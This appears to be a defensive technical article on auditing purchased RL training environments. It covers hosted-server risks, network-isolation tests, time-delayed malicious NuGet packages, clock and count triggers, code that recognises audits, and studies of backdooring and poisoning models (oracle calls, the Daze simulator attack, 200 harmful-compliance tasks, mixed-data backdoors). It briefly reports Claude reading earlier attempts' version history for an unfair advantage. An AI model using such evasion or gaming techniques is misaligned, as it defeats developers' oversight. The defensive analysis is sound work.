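All this pinning depends on the environment running on machines the buyer controls or rents. Hub environments mostly meet this condition. The training system's worker processes load the package, according to Prime Intellect, and the rollouts run in local containers or in ones rented from a cloud provider. But the package can still call outside services. For example, the guide on Mintlify explains how to supply passwords for a hosted judge model and a hosted browser.

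OpenEnv, an open-source framework for training environments, also allows the whole environment to run elsewhere. Its technical committee includes Prime Intellect, Mercor, Nvidia and Microsoft. With OpenEnv, a training program can connect to a container on the developer's machine, an environment hosted on Hugging Face, or any server by its address. If the server belongs to the supplier, the training program sends it the model's actions and receives the results, and the supplier can change the server's code at any time.

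The buyer's pins have no effect there. A lock file fixes the small client program that sends the actions, but not the tasks or the grader. Unlike a fresh container, the server can count rollouts across the whole training run, so a count trigger would take only a few lines of code. The supplier, like the owner of the exchange-rate website, may also recognise an audit by its small number of requests or by the account they come from.

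A supplier may have honest reasons for hosting an environment, such as protecting its code or running a simulator that needs special hardware. It is still safest for the buyer to copy the image to a private registry and run it by its digest. If the supplier won't share the image, the buyer can resend recorded actions from the audit and compare the responses with the originals. This should reveal most accidental changes, but a dishonest supplier could program the server to recognise the repeated actions and return the original responses.

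Running the container locally does not freeze the environment unless the image is specified by digest. OpenEnv's example requests an image by the mutable tag "latest", so it can start a different image from one day to the next.

### Testing that the network is really off

The setting that cuts off network access works differently depending on where a task runs. Harbor's *Network Policy* lists three modes: full access, no access, and access only to approved addresses. On the cloud service Modal, the no-access mode works only for tasks with a single container, while on Google's Kubernetes service it works only for tasks with several. In Prime Intellect's software, tasks with several connected containers require network access on Modal and unrestricted networking on a local machine. A developer who moves a task between providers may therefore lose the isolation the auditor relied on.

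METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives similar advice in the documentation for its testing platform. The platform's guarantees for one type of container system don't carry over to others, so METR tells users to "verify isolation against the provider before relying on it".

Even a written assurance that an environment is isolated can be wrong. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that a misconfiguration had connected several test environments to the internet, although its models had been told that these were simulations without internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither Anthropic nor the outside company that built the environments had known about the connection. The report lists checking every internet path beforehand among the measures that could have helped.

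A developer can test isolation with a small script inside the container. The script tries to contact a server that the developer controls, both by name and by numeric address, and the developer checks whether any request arrived. It should run during setup, the model's attempt and grading, because each phase can have different network rules. The developer also needs to run it once with the network on. If no request arrives then either, the script is faulty, and its earlier failure to connect isn't evidence that the container is isolated.

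Like any other audit, a single test before training can't detect later changes, and somebody may change a network setting halfway through the run. The script takes only seconds, so it can run in every rollout. If a request gets through, the developer should stop training on that environment and set aside its rollouts since it last passed the test.

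## Time-delayed NuGet packages: unchanged code that behaves differently later

A pinned container with no network access still has a clock that any program inside can read. In November 2025 the security company Socket reported nine software packages containing hidden code that depended on the date or on elapsed time. Most would work normally until a day in 2027 or 2028, then start crashing the programs that used them. All the figures below come from Socket's report, Pandya (2025), *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads*.

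In 2023 and 2024, a single account published twelve packages, nine malicious and three harmless, on NuGet, the main public registry for Microsoft's .NET programming platform. Most of the malicious ones helped programs work with databases, and they did that job properly. Each contained about 20 hostile lines among thousands of ordinary ones.

Each time a program ran a database query, the hidden code compared the current date with a stored one. The stored date was 8 August 2027 in one package for Microsoft's SQL Server, and 29 November 2028 in a second SQL Server package and in the packages for two other databases. After the stored date, each query would have a 20% chance of causing the code to shut down the whole program without an error message.

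By contrast, Sharp7Extend, a package aimed at programs that control factory machines, caused crashes from the day of installation and was set to stop causing them on 6 June 2028. It also made 80% of commands to the machines fail while appearing to succeed, but only after a program had been running for 30 to 90 minutes, so a short test would have missed these failures.

The packages had been public for at least ten months, and perhaps almost three years, when Socket reported them to NuGet on 5 November 2025. The range is wide because Pandya gives only the years of publication. By the time of the report, people had downloaded the packages 9,488 times. According to SC Media's *Time-delayed malware spread by nefarious NuGet packages*, they were still available the next day, but NuGet has since removed them.

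Pandya argues that the crashes look like random bugs or failing hardware because they happen by chance. This is plausible for the first crash but becomes less so as the crashes repeat. If each query has a 20% chance of crashing the program, the program has about a 1% chance of getting through twenty queries, and Pandya estimates that an online shop with 100 queries a minute would crash within about three seconds. People would notice that quickly, but they might still have trouble finding the cause because nothing in the software had changed that day.

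Even crude sabotage like this could distort what a model learns in a training environment. Suppose the currency task used one of these packages to read exchange rates from a database. A correct program making two queries during grading would finish 64% of the time, while one making ten would finish 11% of the time. After the trigger date, training would push the model towards programs that query the database as little as possible.

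### Why the hash still matches

The SQL Server package is byte-for-byte identical on 7 and 8 August 2027, so it passes a hash check on both days. A three-day cooldown wouldn't have helped either, since the packages were public for months before anyone reported them.

### Tests that fail after a date

Ordinary software can also start behaving differently by accident, without any change to its code. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, comes with test certificates, which are digital documents used to verify a server's identity until an expiry date. Some expired on 1 June 2022, and the library's tests began to fail, as Chopin reported to the Linux distribution Ubuntu in *openssl*. A script had given most of the certificates a life of 100 years, but Dukhovni (2022) explains in *baffled on old Red Hat Enterprise Linux 6 with OpenSSL 3.0.3* that a programmer had made the expired ones by hand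 with a much shorter life.

The failure also affected people who had pinned everything. Guix, a package manager, can rebuild old software from the exact instructions of an earlier date. *Time travel accident* (Hinsen, 2023) describes using it to get a version of Python from three years before. Guix had to build OpenSSL first, but OpenSSL's tests failed on the expired certificate, which stopped the installation. *bug#58650* (Devos, 2022) quotes another user who had run into the same problem with a slightly later version of OpenSSL and worked around it by setting the computer's date back to 28 May 2022.

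Fixing such a fault in a new release doesn't help anyone who has pinned an old one. A GNU project bug log describes a test in GnuTLS, another encryption library, that was due to fail after 24 October 2020. A developer fixed it that April, but the test still failed for people who built the older version after October.

Debian, another Linux distribution, has searched for these "time bombs" systematically. In Debian's *MBF* (2024), short for "mass bug filing", a developer reports setting a computer's clock to 10 June 2028, the estimated end of support for the next release, and rebuilding that release's packages. About 50 had time bombs. Debian's *Building packages in the future* (2025) reports that the next search found 11 more, and that a few packages had meanwhile begun to fail on 1 January 2025.

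Some tests depend on how much time passes, not on the date. *FlakyGuard* (2025), which presents a tool for repairing unreliable tests, gives an example. The test reads the clock to set a starting time, and a moment later the program reads it again to calculate the earliest time it will accept. If too much time passes between the two readings, a correct program fails. The tool fixed the test by allowing an extra second. Such a test could pass on an auditor's idle computer and fail more often on a training cluster running thousands of containers. OSWorld's expired booking dates are a similar accident on live websites.

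### Activation by count and by chance

A trigger can also depend on how many rollouts have taken place. Suppose an audit runs 500 rollouts, the environment changes at the 10,000th, and training uses 1,000,000. The auditor won't see the change, however carefully they read each rollout, but about 99% of the training rollouts will be altered, whether or not the count includes the audit. An auditor could run 10,000 rollouts instead, but an attacker who expects that can choose a higher number.

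Activation by chance is different because every rollout carries the same risk, including those in the audit. If each rollout is altered with probability p, the probability that an audit of n rollouts includes at least one altered rollout is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1% and n = 500, this is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. The table compares several triggers for the same audit and training run.

| Trigger | Probability that the audit includes an altered rollout | Altered rollouts in training |
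|---|---|---|
| From the 10,000th rollout | 0% | 990,001 |
| From a date halfway through training | 0% | about 500,000 |
| 1% chance per rollout | 99.3% | about 10,000 |
| 0.1% chance per rollout | 39% | about 1,000 |
| 0.01% chance per rollout | 5% | about 100 |

A larger audit is more likely to include an altered rollout. If 0.1% of rollouts are altered, the auditor needs to sample 2,995 to have a 95% chance of including at least one. But the auditor also has to recognise it. If the auditor would notice only half of the altered rollouts, the 39% chance of detecting one falls to 22%.

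An alteration that triggers at random is also hard to confirm. An auditor who sees a strange score will probably run the task again, and if the alteration triggers in only 0.1% of runs, the second run will almost certainly look normal. The auditor may then blame the first result on an unreliable test. Prime Intellect's check, which retried a correct fix when it failed, would classify a rare deliberate failure as instability.

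An attacker can combine triggers, as in the database packages. If a package alters only 0.1% of rollouts, and only after a certain date, auditors can't see the change before that date and few failures will be visible afterwards.

### Removing the counter

Starting every rollout in a fresh container resets any counter inside it, and developers have other reasons to use fresh containers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends a clean environment for each attempt because leftover files, cached data and exhausted resources can make several attempts fail together. Leftovers can also raise scores. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts.

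A counter can still persist outside the container, for example in the training system's memory. The system's worker processes load code from Environments Hub packages and may keep it running through thousands of rollouts, so a single variable in the grader can count them. Restarting the workers often would limit the count, and running the grader in its own fresh container would remove the variable.

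Code could also use data about the host machine to estimate how many rollouts had come before, without storing anything. An ordinary Linux container can usually read how long its host has been running and how many processes the host has started in that time. Starting a new virtual machine for each rollout hides these numbers.

Cutting off the network prevents the environment from keeping its count on a remote server. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) shows how developers can arrange this for coding tasks. An AI agent writes each container's build instructions while the network is on, and must install everything the tests need during the build because they later run offline. The agent must also supply a short command that confirms the test program can start without a connection.

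The training system may still accidentally pass a count to an offline container. If it names each rollout's folder with a running number, code in the container can read that number. Random folder names avoid this.

### Fixing the clock

A date trigger still works in a fresh container with no network connection. The developer can keep it from firing by setting the clock to the date of the audit, say 1 March 2026, at the start of every rollout and letting it run from there. Code set to activate in August 2027 then never does so during training, even if nobody knows it is there. The grader's clock needs the same setting.

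Containers make this awkward because they share their host's clock. Linux can give a container separate values for some clocks, but not for the one that holds the date, according to Linux man-pages' *time_namespaces(7)*. A common workaround is faketime, which gives a program a false date by placing a small library between it and the operating system. This doesn't work on statically linked programs, which carry their own copies of the system libraries, and some other programs bypass it, according to Debian's *FAKETIME(1)*. *Themis* (2026), on testing file systems, adds that this method doesn't change the timestamps that the Linux kernel writes to disk.

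Faketime is therefore good enough for testing certificate expiry in most programs, but not for testing code designed to find the real date. A virtual machine is safer because it has its own clock. The Debian developer used one and removed the services that sync its clock to real time.

Changing the clock can cause new failures. After the OpenSSL problem, Hinsen (2023) tried setting the computer's clock back three years, but Guix then rejected a different certificate. Such failures are less likely in a container that never contacts the outside world. The clock should also keep running. The faketime manual warns that freezing it may break the application, and a program waiting for ten seconds to pass would wait forever.

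*Reproducible Containers* (Navarro Leija, Shiptoski and colleagues, 2020) describes DetTrace, a container that makes everything a program does depend only on the files it starts with. When the program requests the time, DetTrace returns a value based on the number of requests so far. It supplies random numbers from a generator with a chosen starting value, or seed. With DetTrace, 12,130 Debian packages came out identical each time the researchers built them. The builds took 3.49 times as long on average, but a scientific workload that was mostly calculation slowed by less than 2%. Meta (2022) released an open-source successor, Hermit, and lists unreliable tests among its uses.

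Fixing the seed doesn't remove a random trigger, but it lets the auditor reproduce a strange rollout by replaying the same actions, and then look for the cause. In training, however, the model's actions vary, and code can use them in place of a random number. For example, the code could hash the model's patch and alter the score only if the hash begins with certain digits, which would affect about one patch in a thousand.

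DetTrace also has limits against hostile code. Navarro Leija and colleagues found one family of processor instructions that DetTrace can't intercept and whose results can be unpredictable. DetTrace hides these instructions from programs that check for them, but a hostile program can use them without checking.

### Moving the clock forward

An auditor can also set the clock ahead, as the Debian developer did, to look for triggers before their dates arrive. The developer can then repair the faults this exposes, whereas a fixed clock only keeps them inactive.

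The result depends on the dates the auditor tries. A test on Debian's chosen date, 10 June 2028, would have triggered the package set for August 2027 but not those set for November 2028. It would also have missed Sharp7Extend's crashes, which stop four days earlier, although a test on the real date would have found them. A test that moves the clock forward a month at a time could miss code that is active for only a week.

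If the code also acts at random, an auditor needs to run many rollouts for each date. The database packages would be easy to catch because twenty queries are almost certain to cause a crash. But if the code altered only 0.1% of rollouts, an auditor would need 2,995 rollouts per date to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one altered rollout, or about 36,000 for twelve dates.

Shifting the clock also causes false alarms. The Debian developer found that some packages failed only because they tried to use the internet, where real certificates appeared to have expired. The package installer needed a special setting to keep it from rejecting its package lists as out of date.

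Courtès (2023), a Guix maintainer who replied to Hinsen, saw "no bullet-proof way to avoid these time bombs" and planned to run old builds in virtual machines set to a past date. A fixed clock also protects training environments better than tests with a shifted clock do, because nobody has to guess the trigger date. Those tests are still useful for environments that have to use the real clock.

### Reading the code

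Socket published its findings 21 months before the first database trigger was due. Pandya recommends looking for code that depends on time or chance, and in most of the database packages that code was short and easy to read. For example, the 2027 date is written as plain numbers for the year, month and day, next to a command that ends the program.

A reviewer can search an environment and its packages for every place where they read the clock, draw random numbers or save something for later. But harmless software does all of this constantly, to write logs, set time limits and store temporary files, so it helps to trace how each value is used. A date that decides whether a test passes needs an explanation, while one written to a log is usually harmless.

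Some triggers don't read the clock directly. The OpenSSL tests depended on a date inside a certificate, and other code could use the timestamp of a new file. Packages may also be compiled, as these were, so the reviewer has to reconstruct the code before reading it. Even then, part of Sharp7Extend was misleading because it appeared to read an encrypted trigger date from a settings file. The package included no such setting, so the read always failed, and the error handler set the delay of 30 to 90 minutes.

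### Code that recognises an audit

An attacker can also write code that changes its behavior when it detects an inspection, instead of relying on a date or a counter. It could check the machine's name, the number of processors or whether an auditing program is present. The tool rlenv-audit shares a Python installation with the environment it examines, so the environment's code could look for it. The code could also detect a clock set two years ahead if the newest files on the machine are two years older than the clock's date.

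*Determinator*, an operating system described in *Efficient System-Enforced Deterministic Parallelism* (2010), addresses part of this problem. Its designers treat repeatable execution as a security principle, so that hostile code can't behave differently when an investigator replays a recorded run. Only recorded runs can be replayed, though, and Navarro Leija and colleagues note that Determinator doesn't make time repeatable.

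Removing the differences between the audit and training is more practical. The auditor can use the training system itself, with the same image, clock setting, machine type and naming scheme, and keep auditing tools out of the container. Code that checks those details then gets the same results in both places.

The model's own work is harder to disguise from code in the environment. Late in training, the model may write patches that no model available at the audit would have written, and the code could activate only when it receives one. Resetting the container, cutting off the network and fixing the clock don't affect such a trigger. A reviewer might find it by reading the code. Inspecting rollouts during training might also expose it, because those rollouts would include the kind of work that sets it off.

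## Four experiments on what poisoned training teaches a model and how little it takes

The damage from a changed environment depends on what a model learns from altered rollouts and how many it needs to learn it. Researchers have studied both questions by planting *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that ordinary tests tend to miss, often because they appear only in response to a trigger such as a particular word.

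In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang (2026) taught models to consult an attacker's online service and then trained them normally. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) altered a simulator but left the rewards unchanged. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) added 200 poisoned tasks to a training set. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned examples that did little by themselves created a backdoor when mixed with clean ones.

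None of these experiments changed the environment partway through a training run. Zhang's comes closest, because the owner of the online service can change its answers while the model is training. The other three show only the effects such a change could have.

| Experiment | What the researchers trained | What they poisoned | What an attacker can change during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | Examples used before reinforcement learning | The service's answers |
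| Rathbun and colleagues | Agents for simulated robots and Atari games | The simulator, before its release | Nothing |
| Guo and colleagues | Five language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters | 200 tasks, before training | Nothing |
| Clarke and colleagues | Mainly language models with 4 and 8 billion parameters | Fine-tuning examples, before training | Nothing |

### A rare habit that earns rewards

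Zhang began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written examples. Poisoned examples taught the model to call the attacker's service, which Zhang refers to as an oracle. Zhang then trained the model with reinforcement learning, without changing that stage's data, reward function or training loop.

After the fine-tuning, the attack succeeded in at most 0.2% of cases. After reinforcement learning, it succeeded in 40% to 98% of cases on inputs like those used in training, and in 13% to 30% on held-out tests.

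The habit spread because the attacker can set up the service to always return correct answers, so a call earns more reward than the model's own attempts. Suppose a model trained with GRPO calls the service in 0.2% of attempts. In 1,000 hard tasks with eight attempts each, it makes about 16 calls. If a call produces the only correct answer in its group, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight, and the other seven get −0.38. The advantage shrinks as calls become common. If seven of the eight attempts make successful calls and the other fails, each call gets only +0.38. A call gets no advantage on tasks the model already solves every time, so hard tasks probably do most to spread the habit.

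Reinforcement learning can strengthen a behaviour only if it occurs at least once. So where Zhang measured a 0% success rate before reinforcement learning, the habit was presumably present but too rare to show up in the test.

An audit of the data, the reward and the training loop would find nothing wrong here, because the tasks are genuine, the grader rewards only correct answers, and the algorithm works as it should. Such an audit leaves out the starting weights and the service that the model contacts. An auditor learns P(o, r | a, F, X, t, n) only for the actions a that the auditor's model takes. A clean model would have no reason to call the service, and the poisoned one might call it once in 500 attempts. The service is part of X, the state of everything outside the container, so its owner controls it as a website's owner controls remote content.

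Zhang also found that the service's answers could leave the model with biases, such as a preference for certain brands, that persisted in deployment even when the model made no calls to the service. A plausible explanation is that training reinforces everything in a successful attempt, including parts that had nothing to do with its success. In the currency task, the service could return a correct patch that happens to use one company's exchange-rate library. The patch would pass all twenty tests, and training would reinforce the choice of library along with the repair.

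The owner could also return neutral patches for the first two weeks of a run and start favouring the company in the third. Anyone who inspected the early patches would then find no bias.

Without network access, the calls would fail and the model would get no reward for making them. If tasks need the network, the developer can allow only approved addresses, although this doesn't help if the service runs behind an approved address. Counting outgoing requests by destination would also help, because a single call may look harmless but a rise from one attempt in 500 to two in five would stand out. Zhang likewise recommends monitoring the model's behaviour during and after reinforcement learning.

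Automated review did much worse. Traditional guard models, which screen inputs and outputs for harmful content, didn't flag the mechanism. Language models acting as auditors reached a precision of 4.5%, even after their prompts were repeatedly refined, so about 21 of every 22 alarms were false.

Precision depends on how rare the problem is as well as on the auditor's skill. Suppose two auditors each catch 90% of bad rollouts with a precision of 4.5%. If 1% of the first auditor's rollouts are bad, it wrongly flags about 19% of the good ones. If only 0.1% of the second auditor's rollouts are bad, it wrongly flags about 2% of the good ones. The second auditor is far better, but in a run of a million rollouts it would still raise about 19,000 false alarms while finding 900 bad rollouts. Someone would have to check all the flagged rollouts or find a second test to narrow them down.

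Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't amplify every backdoor. *Kerkoporta* (2026) planted one in two coding models. Its success rate went from 94.8% to 96.2% after 12 steps of reinforcement learning in the model with 4 billion parameters, and from 84.1% to 83.8% after 22 steps in the one with 9 billion. The difference is probably that Zhang's oracle helps with ordinary tasks, while a backdoor that responds only to an attacker's trigger earns no extra reward when the trigger is absent. Normal training is therefore unlikely to strengthen or remove it.

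Later training can also hide signs of tampering. In the smaller *Kerkoporta* model, planting the backdoor cut the average score on a set of command-line tasks from 31.0 to 24.1, a drop that might make a developer suspicious. Twelve steps of reinforcement learning then raised it to 35.6. The larger model's average score fell from 40.9 to 35.8 and recovered only to 36.5. *Kerkoporta* also reports that an attacker can tie a backdoor to one harness, the program the model runs in, so a model could pass an audit in one harness and misbehave in another.

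Poison can enter even earlier, during pretraining. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Zhang, 2026) trained models with up to 4 billion parameters from scratch on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then turned them into command-line agents with clean training. The largest still ran the attacker's commands about 92% of the time when the trigger was present. A developer who starts from someone else's weights therefore can't rely on a clean environment alone.

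### Correct rewards for altered events

Unlike Zhang, who used a model with a planted habit, Rathbun and colleagues at Northeastern University started with an untouched agent and tampered with the environment. Many robotics simulators only receive an action and return the next state, while the developer's own code calculates the reward. Earlier backdoor attacks needed to read or change the rewards, which the author of such a simulator can't do. The researchers designed an attack called Daze that works without access to the rewards.

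The simulator occasionally adds a trigger to what the agent sees, for example by altering some pixels. If the agent responds with the attacker's chosen action, the simulator continues normally. If the agent does anything else, the simulator replaces several of the agent's actions with random ones. Random actions do badly at almost any task, so the agent's reward falls. The agent therefore learns to take the chosen action whenever it sees the trigger.

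The argument rests on a simple inequality. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. Then, for every state,

max over a of Q(s, a) ≥ average over random a′ of Q(s, a′)

because the best action can't be worse than the average one. Rathbun and colleagues also assume that acting at random is never part of the best strategy, which holds for nearly any task worth training on. They then prove that a strategy is optimal in the altered simulator only if it takes the chosen action on seeing the trigger and otherwise performs as well as a normal agent.

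In tests on simulated robots and Atari games, Daze did as well as or better than older attacks that had more access. An agent transferred to a real wheeled robot normally crossed an intersection without hitting another robot, but it accelerated and crashed when the trigger appeared.

An auditor could examine the grader line by line and find no fault, because every reward is correct. The agent did perform badly after the simulator scrambled its actions, and the grader scored what happened. A better check compares the actions the agent chose with the actions the simulator carried out. In a coding environment, the developer could log each command when the model issues it and again when the container runs it, provided that the second log comes from outside the container.

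The hidden code in Sharp7Extend had a similar effect on what a program did, making most commands to factory machines fail while appearing to succeed. But it failed commands regardless of what the program did next, so an agent had no particular action to learn. Daze teaches an agent a particular action by making the failures depend on what the agent does.

This study did not train any language models, and the attack might transfer poorly to them. An agent has to try the attacker's chosen action before training can reinforce it. An Atari player has at most 18 actions and will soon try them all, but a language model could write an enormous number of different commands and might never try the right one. An attacker could avoid this problem by choosing a command that models already use occasionally, or by planting a weak tendency beforehand, as Zhang did.

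The researchers built the attack into the simulator before training, so the experiment doesn't involve a later change. But a malicious update could add the same code after an audit, and pinning the audited version would block that update.

### Two hundred poisoned tasks

Guo and colleagues, at Harbin Institute of Technology and Huawei, studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a fixed rule checks each answer. They changed only the tasks, not the rule.

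Each poisoned task combined an ordinary question with a harmful request. Its instructions and worked examples led the model to stop before answering the question if it refused the request. The grader scored only the answer to the ordinary question, and scored it correctly every time. A refusal therefore lost the reward, while a model that complied and then answered the question correctly earned it.

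Safety-trained models usually refuse such requests, but the researchers found that the models sometimes comply if asked often enough. Training then made compliance common, as it had with calls to Zhang's oracle.

The researchers added 200 poisoned tasks to each of three training sets, which contained about 8,000 maths problems, 13,000 science questions and 10,000 coding problems. The table shows how often each model produced harmful output when the trigger was present, before and after training on maths. The last column gives each model's accuracy on maths tests after clean and after poisoned training.

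| Model | Before training | After clean training | With 200 poisoned tasks | Maths accuracy, clean and poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.1% | 13.5% | 74.4% | 62.1% and 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9% | 15.6% | 67.1% | 64.7% and 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.1% | 11.2% | 64.3% | 68.5% and 68.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6% | 25.7% | 73.2% | 21.3% and 21.2% |
| Llama3-8B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 75.7% | 37.9% and 38.1% |

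Across all five models and three subjects, the average rate of harmful output rose from 14% before training to 69% after. The abstract reports an average safety loss of 73%, more than the 55-point rise in these results. The effect is large by either figure, but it doesn't show in the accuracy scores, and without the trigger the poisoned models were about as safe as those trained on clean tasks.

Guo and colleagues chose the 200 tasks by trying candidates on several Llama 3 models and keeping those on which success varied most between attempts. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts with equal scores, so this method selected the tasks with the strongest signal. Tasks corrupted by accident would not be selected this way, so 200 of them would probably have much less effect. The Llama3-8B result may overstate how well the attack works, since the researchers chose the tasks using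 models from the same family, but the tasks also worked on the unrelated Qwen and Mistral models.

The 200 poisoned tasks also gave each model 8,000 poisoned rollouts, because each model made eight attempts per task and went through the data five times (200 × 8 × 5). Exposure is counted in rollouts, so a developer who wants to limit it should compare the limit with 8,000 rather than 200.

Anyone who read one of these tasks would probably notice the harmful request, so a careful audit should catch the poisoned ones. They would be more dangerous in an environment that downloads its tasks from the supplier and receives the poisoned ones after the audit. The experiment did not test this, because the poisoned tasks were in the training set from the start.

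### Clean data that completes a backdoor

Guo and colleagues also trained their models on the 200 poisoned tasks alone, and the average rate of harmful output was almost as high, at about 67%. An auditor who tested that set by training a small model on it would have found the backdoor. Clarke and colleagues describe poisoned data that can pass such a test.

In their main experiment, they told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only answers made up entirely of numbers, so no German words remained. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, it never answered in German, even when the user was called Michael. They then added 100,000 lists that the normal model had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else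 in English.

A model can pick up a trait from unrelated data in this way if it has the same starting weights as the model that wrote the data, an effect called subliminal learning. The new finding is that the poisoned lists need clean data mixed in to have this effect. Longer training doesn't explain the difference, because the poisoned lists alone had no effect after as many training steps as the largest mixture. Even twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German in at most 4% of answers.

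The researchers suggest that the model can't tell which feature of the poisoned data goes with the trait. Every poisoned example contains both a number task and the name Michael, and fine-tuning tends to attribute the trait to the task, which is the larger feature. Ordinary questions contain no number task, so the trait doesn't show. Clean number tasks without German rule out that explanation and leave the name. A simple regression model gives the share L of the trait that appears on ordinary questions from Michael:

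L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that matches the poisoned task. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises L to 76%. The researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the close match with the measured 0% and 72% is weak evidence for the explanation.

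The effect doesn't depend on subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to answer a user named Michael with obsolete bird names from an 1838 book. After training on 600 such examples, at most 10% of its answers to Michael's other questions sounded as if they came from the 19th century. Adding 20,000 examples that paired other users' names with birds whose names are still in use raised this to 71.9%, although the model that judged the answers was lenient. In a small image classifier, mislabelled digits with a white patch had a similar effect once the researchers added correctly labelled digits without the patch.

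Another of their tests is more relevant to developers who buy environments. It used examples of *reward hacking*, in which a model games the scoring of a task instead of doing it properly. Developers sometimes add an *inoculation prompt* to such examples, an instruction that openly asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model will not show it when nobody asks. After training only on hacking examples with this prompt, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time with the prompt present, compared with 4.3% before training. When the training set was the same size but had 20% hacking examples and 80% clean ones, the rate was 15.7% with the prompt and stayed at 4.5% under a normal prompt.

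Suppose an audit finds that one supplier's environment is easy to cheat, and the developer adds an inoculation prompt only to that environment. The supplier's other tasks, which lack the prompt, could serve as the clean contrast. A safety test using the normal prompt would miss the result.

Auditing one environment in isolation has the same weakness. A buyer might train a small model on a single supplier's coding tasks, test it thoroughly and find nothing unusual. The main run would also include coding tasks from other suppliers, and that contrast could turn a feature found only in the first supplier's tasks, such as the wording at the top of every prompt, into the trigger. Adding a clean environment to the run could therefore activate the poison in an old one, even though every file still matched its hash.

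This is an extrapolation from supervised fine-tuning of small models on data built for the purpose. Clarke and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, and nearly all their language-model tests used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. The optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into weight updates, also mattered, and the German backdoor never appeared with a simpler one. These conditions make it hard to say how often a production run would show the effect.

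The clean data usually has to resemble the poison. Replacing the clean examples in the reward-hacking test with general instructions lowered the misalignment rate from 15.7% to 9.7%, and replacing them with maths problems lowered it to 6.0%. A run with many similar coding environments may therefore be more vulnerable than one with a few unrelated tasks.

An auditor can test for this by training a small model on the environment together with a sample of the data that will accompany it. The test questions should include the supplier's usual wording, since that is a likely trigger. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing data from different sources, but they have not tested this. For purchased environments, this could just mean rewriting every task into one template, but a supplier could still leave a trigger in a variable name or a folder structure.

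### Amount, timing and model size

It is unclear whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor regardless of the amount of clean text. They also cite work in which attacks on training from human feedback failed when the poisoned share was below about 5%. In their own tests, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones. The same share could have a strong effect in a large dataset and none in a small one.

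If the count of altered rollouts matters more than their share, a longer run gives an attacker more chances to reach the necessary count without raising the share. But spreading the poison very thinly may weaken it. Clarke and colleagues found that extra clean data reduced the effect once the average training batch contained less than one poisoned example. Guo and colleagues say that 200 tasks are enough regardless of the dataset's size. However, the three main training sets had 8,000 to 13,000 tasks, which is too narrow a range to show whether this holds for a much larger run.

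The experiments are also weak evidence about a switch that happens late. Guo and colleagues and Clarke and colleagues mixed poisoned and clean data throughout training. After a late switch, the altered rollouts would arrive together, following more clean training and perhaps with little clean training afterward. In *Kerkoporta*, a backdoor survived up to 22 steps of clean reinforcement learning almost unchanged. But when Clarke and colleagues trained all the weights of Gemma-3-4b-it instead of using LoRA, the German backdoor usually appeared and then vanished as training continued. A developer who discovers a switch therefore can't rely on further clean training instead of restoring earlier weights.

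Model size had no consistent effect on vulnerability. Among the Qwen2.5 models trained on maths, the rate of harmful output fell from 74.4% with 3 billion parameters to 64.3% with 14 billion, but in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* larger models were easier to poison. All the models in these experiments are small by commercial standards, except possibly Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model whose size Anthropic has not published. It was also vulnerable in Zhang's experiment.

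## A worked training run: when to audit and how many rollouts to sample

How soon a developer notices a changed environment depends on how many rollouts are inspected, and when. Suppose a developer trains on 5,000 rollouts a day for ten days. For the first three days, the environment behaves as it did at the audit. From the start of day 4, a change alters 2% of the rollouts at random, or 100 a day, so 700 altered rollouts reach training if nobody notices. A reviewer who reads an altered rollout recognises it with probability d = 0.6. The developer can review at most 500 rollouts and stops the run as soon as a reviewer recognises an altered one.

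### Four ways to spend 500 reviews

If all 500 reviews happen before admission, the chance of detection is zero because there is nothing to find yet. The audit tool rlenv-audit also does all its reviews before admission.

At the end of each day, the developer could instead review 50 rollouts drawn at random from that day's 5,000. From day 4, each rollout in the sample has a 0.02 × 0.6 = 1.2% chance of exposing the change. The chance that a day's sample exposes it is 1 − 0.988⁵⁰, or about 45%. Over seven days it is 1 − 0.988³⁵⁰, or about 98.5%.

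| Schedule | Detection by the end of day 5 | Detection by the end of the run | Average number of altered rollouts in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 before admission | 0% | 0% | 700 |
| 250 before admission, then 25 a day | 45% | 88% | about 340 |
| 50 a day | 70% | 98.5% | about 220 |
| 500 on day 10 | 0% | 99.8% | 700 |

The last schedule is the most likely to detect the change, but by the time it does, all 700 altered rollouts have reached training. The developer learns that the model is suspect and has to repeat most of the run. Exposure is therefore a better basis for comparing schedules than the chance of detection.

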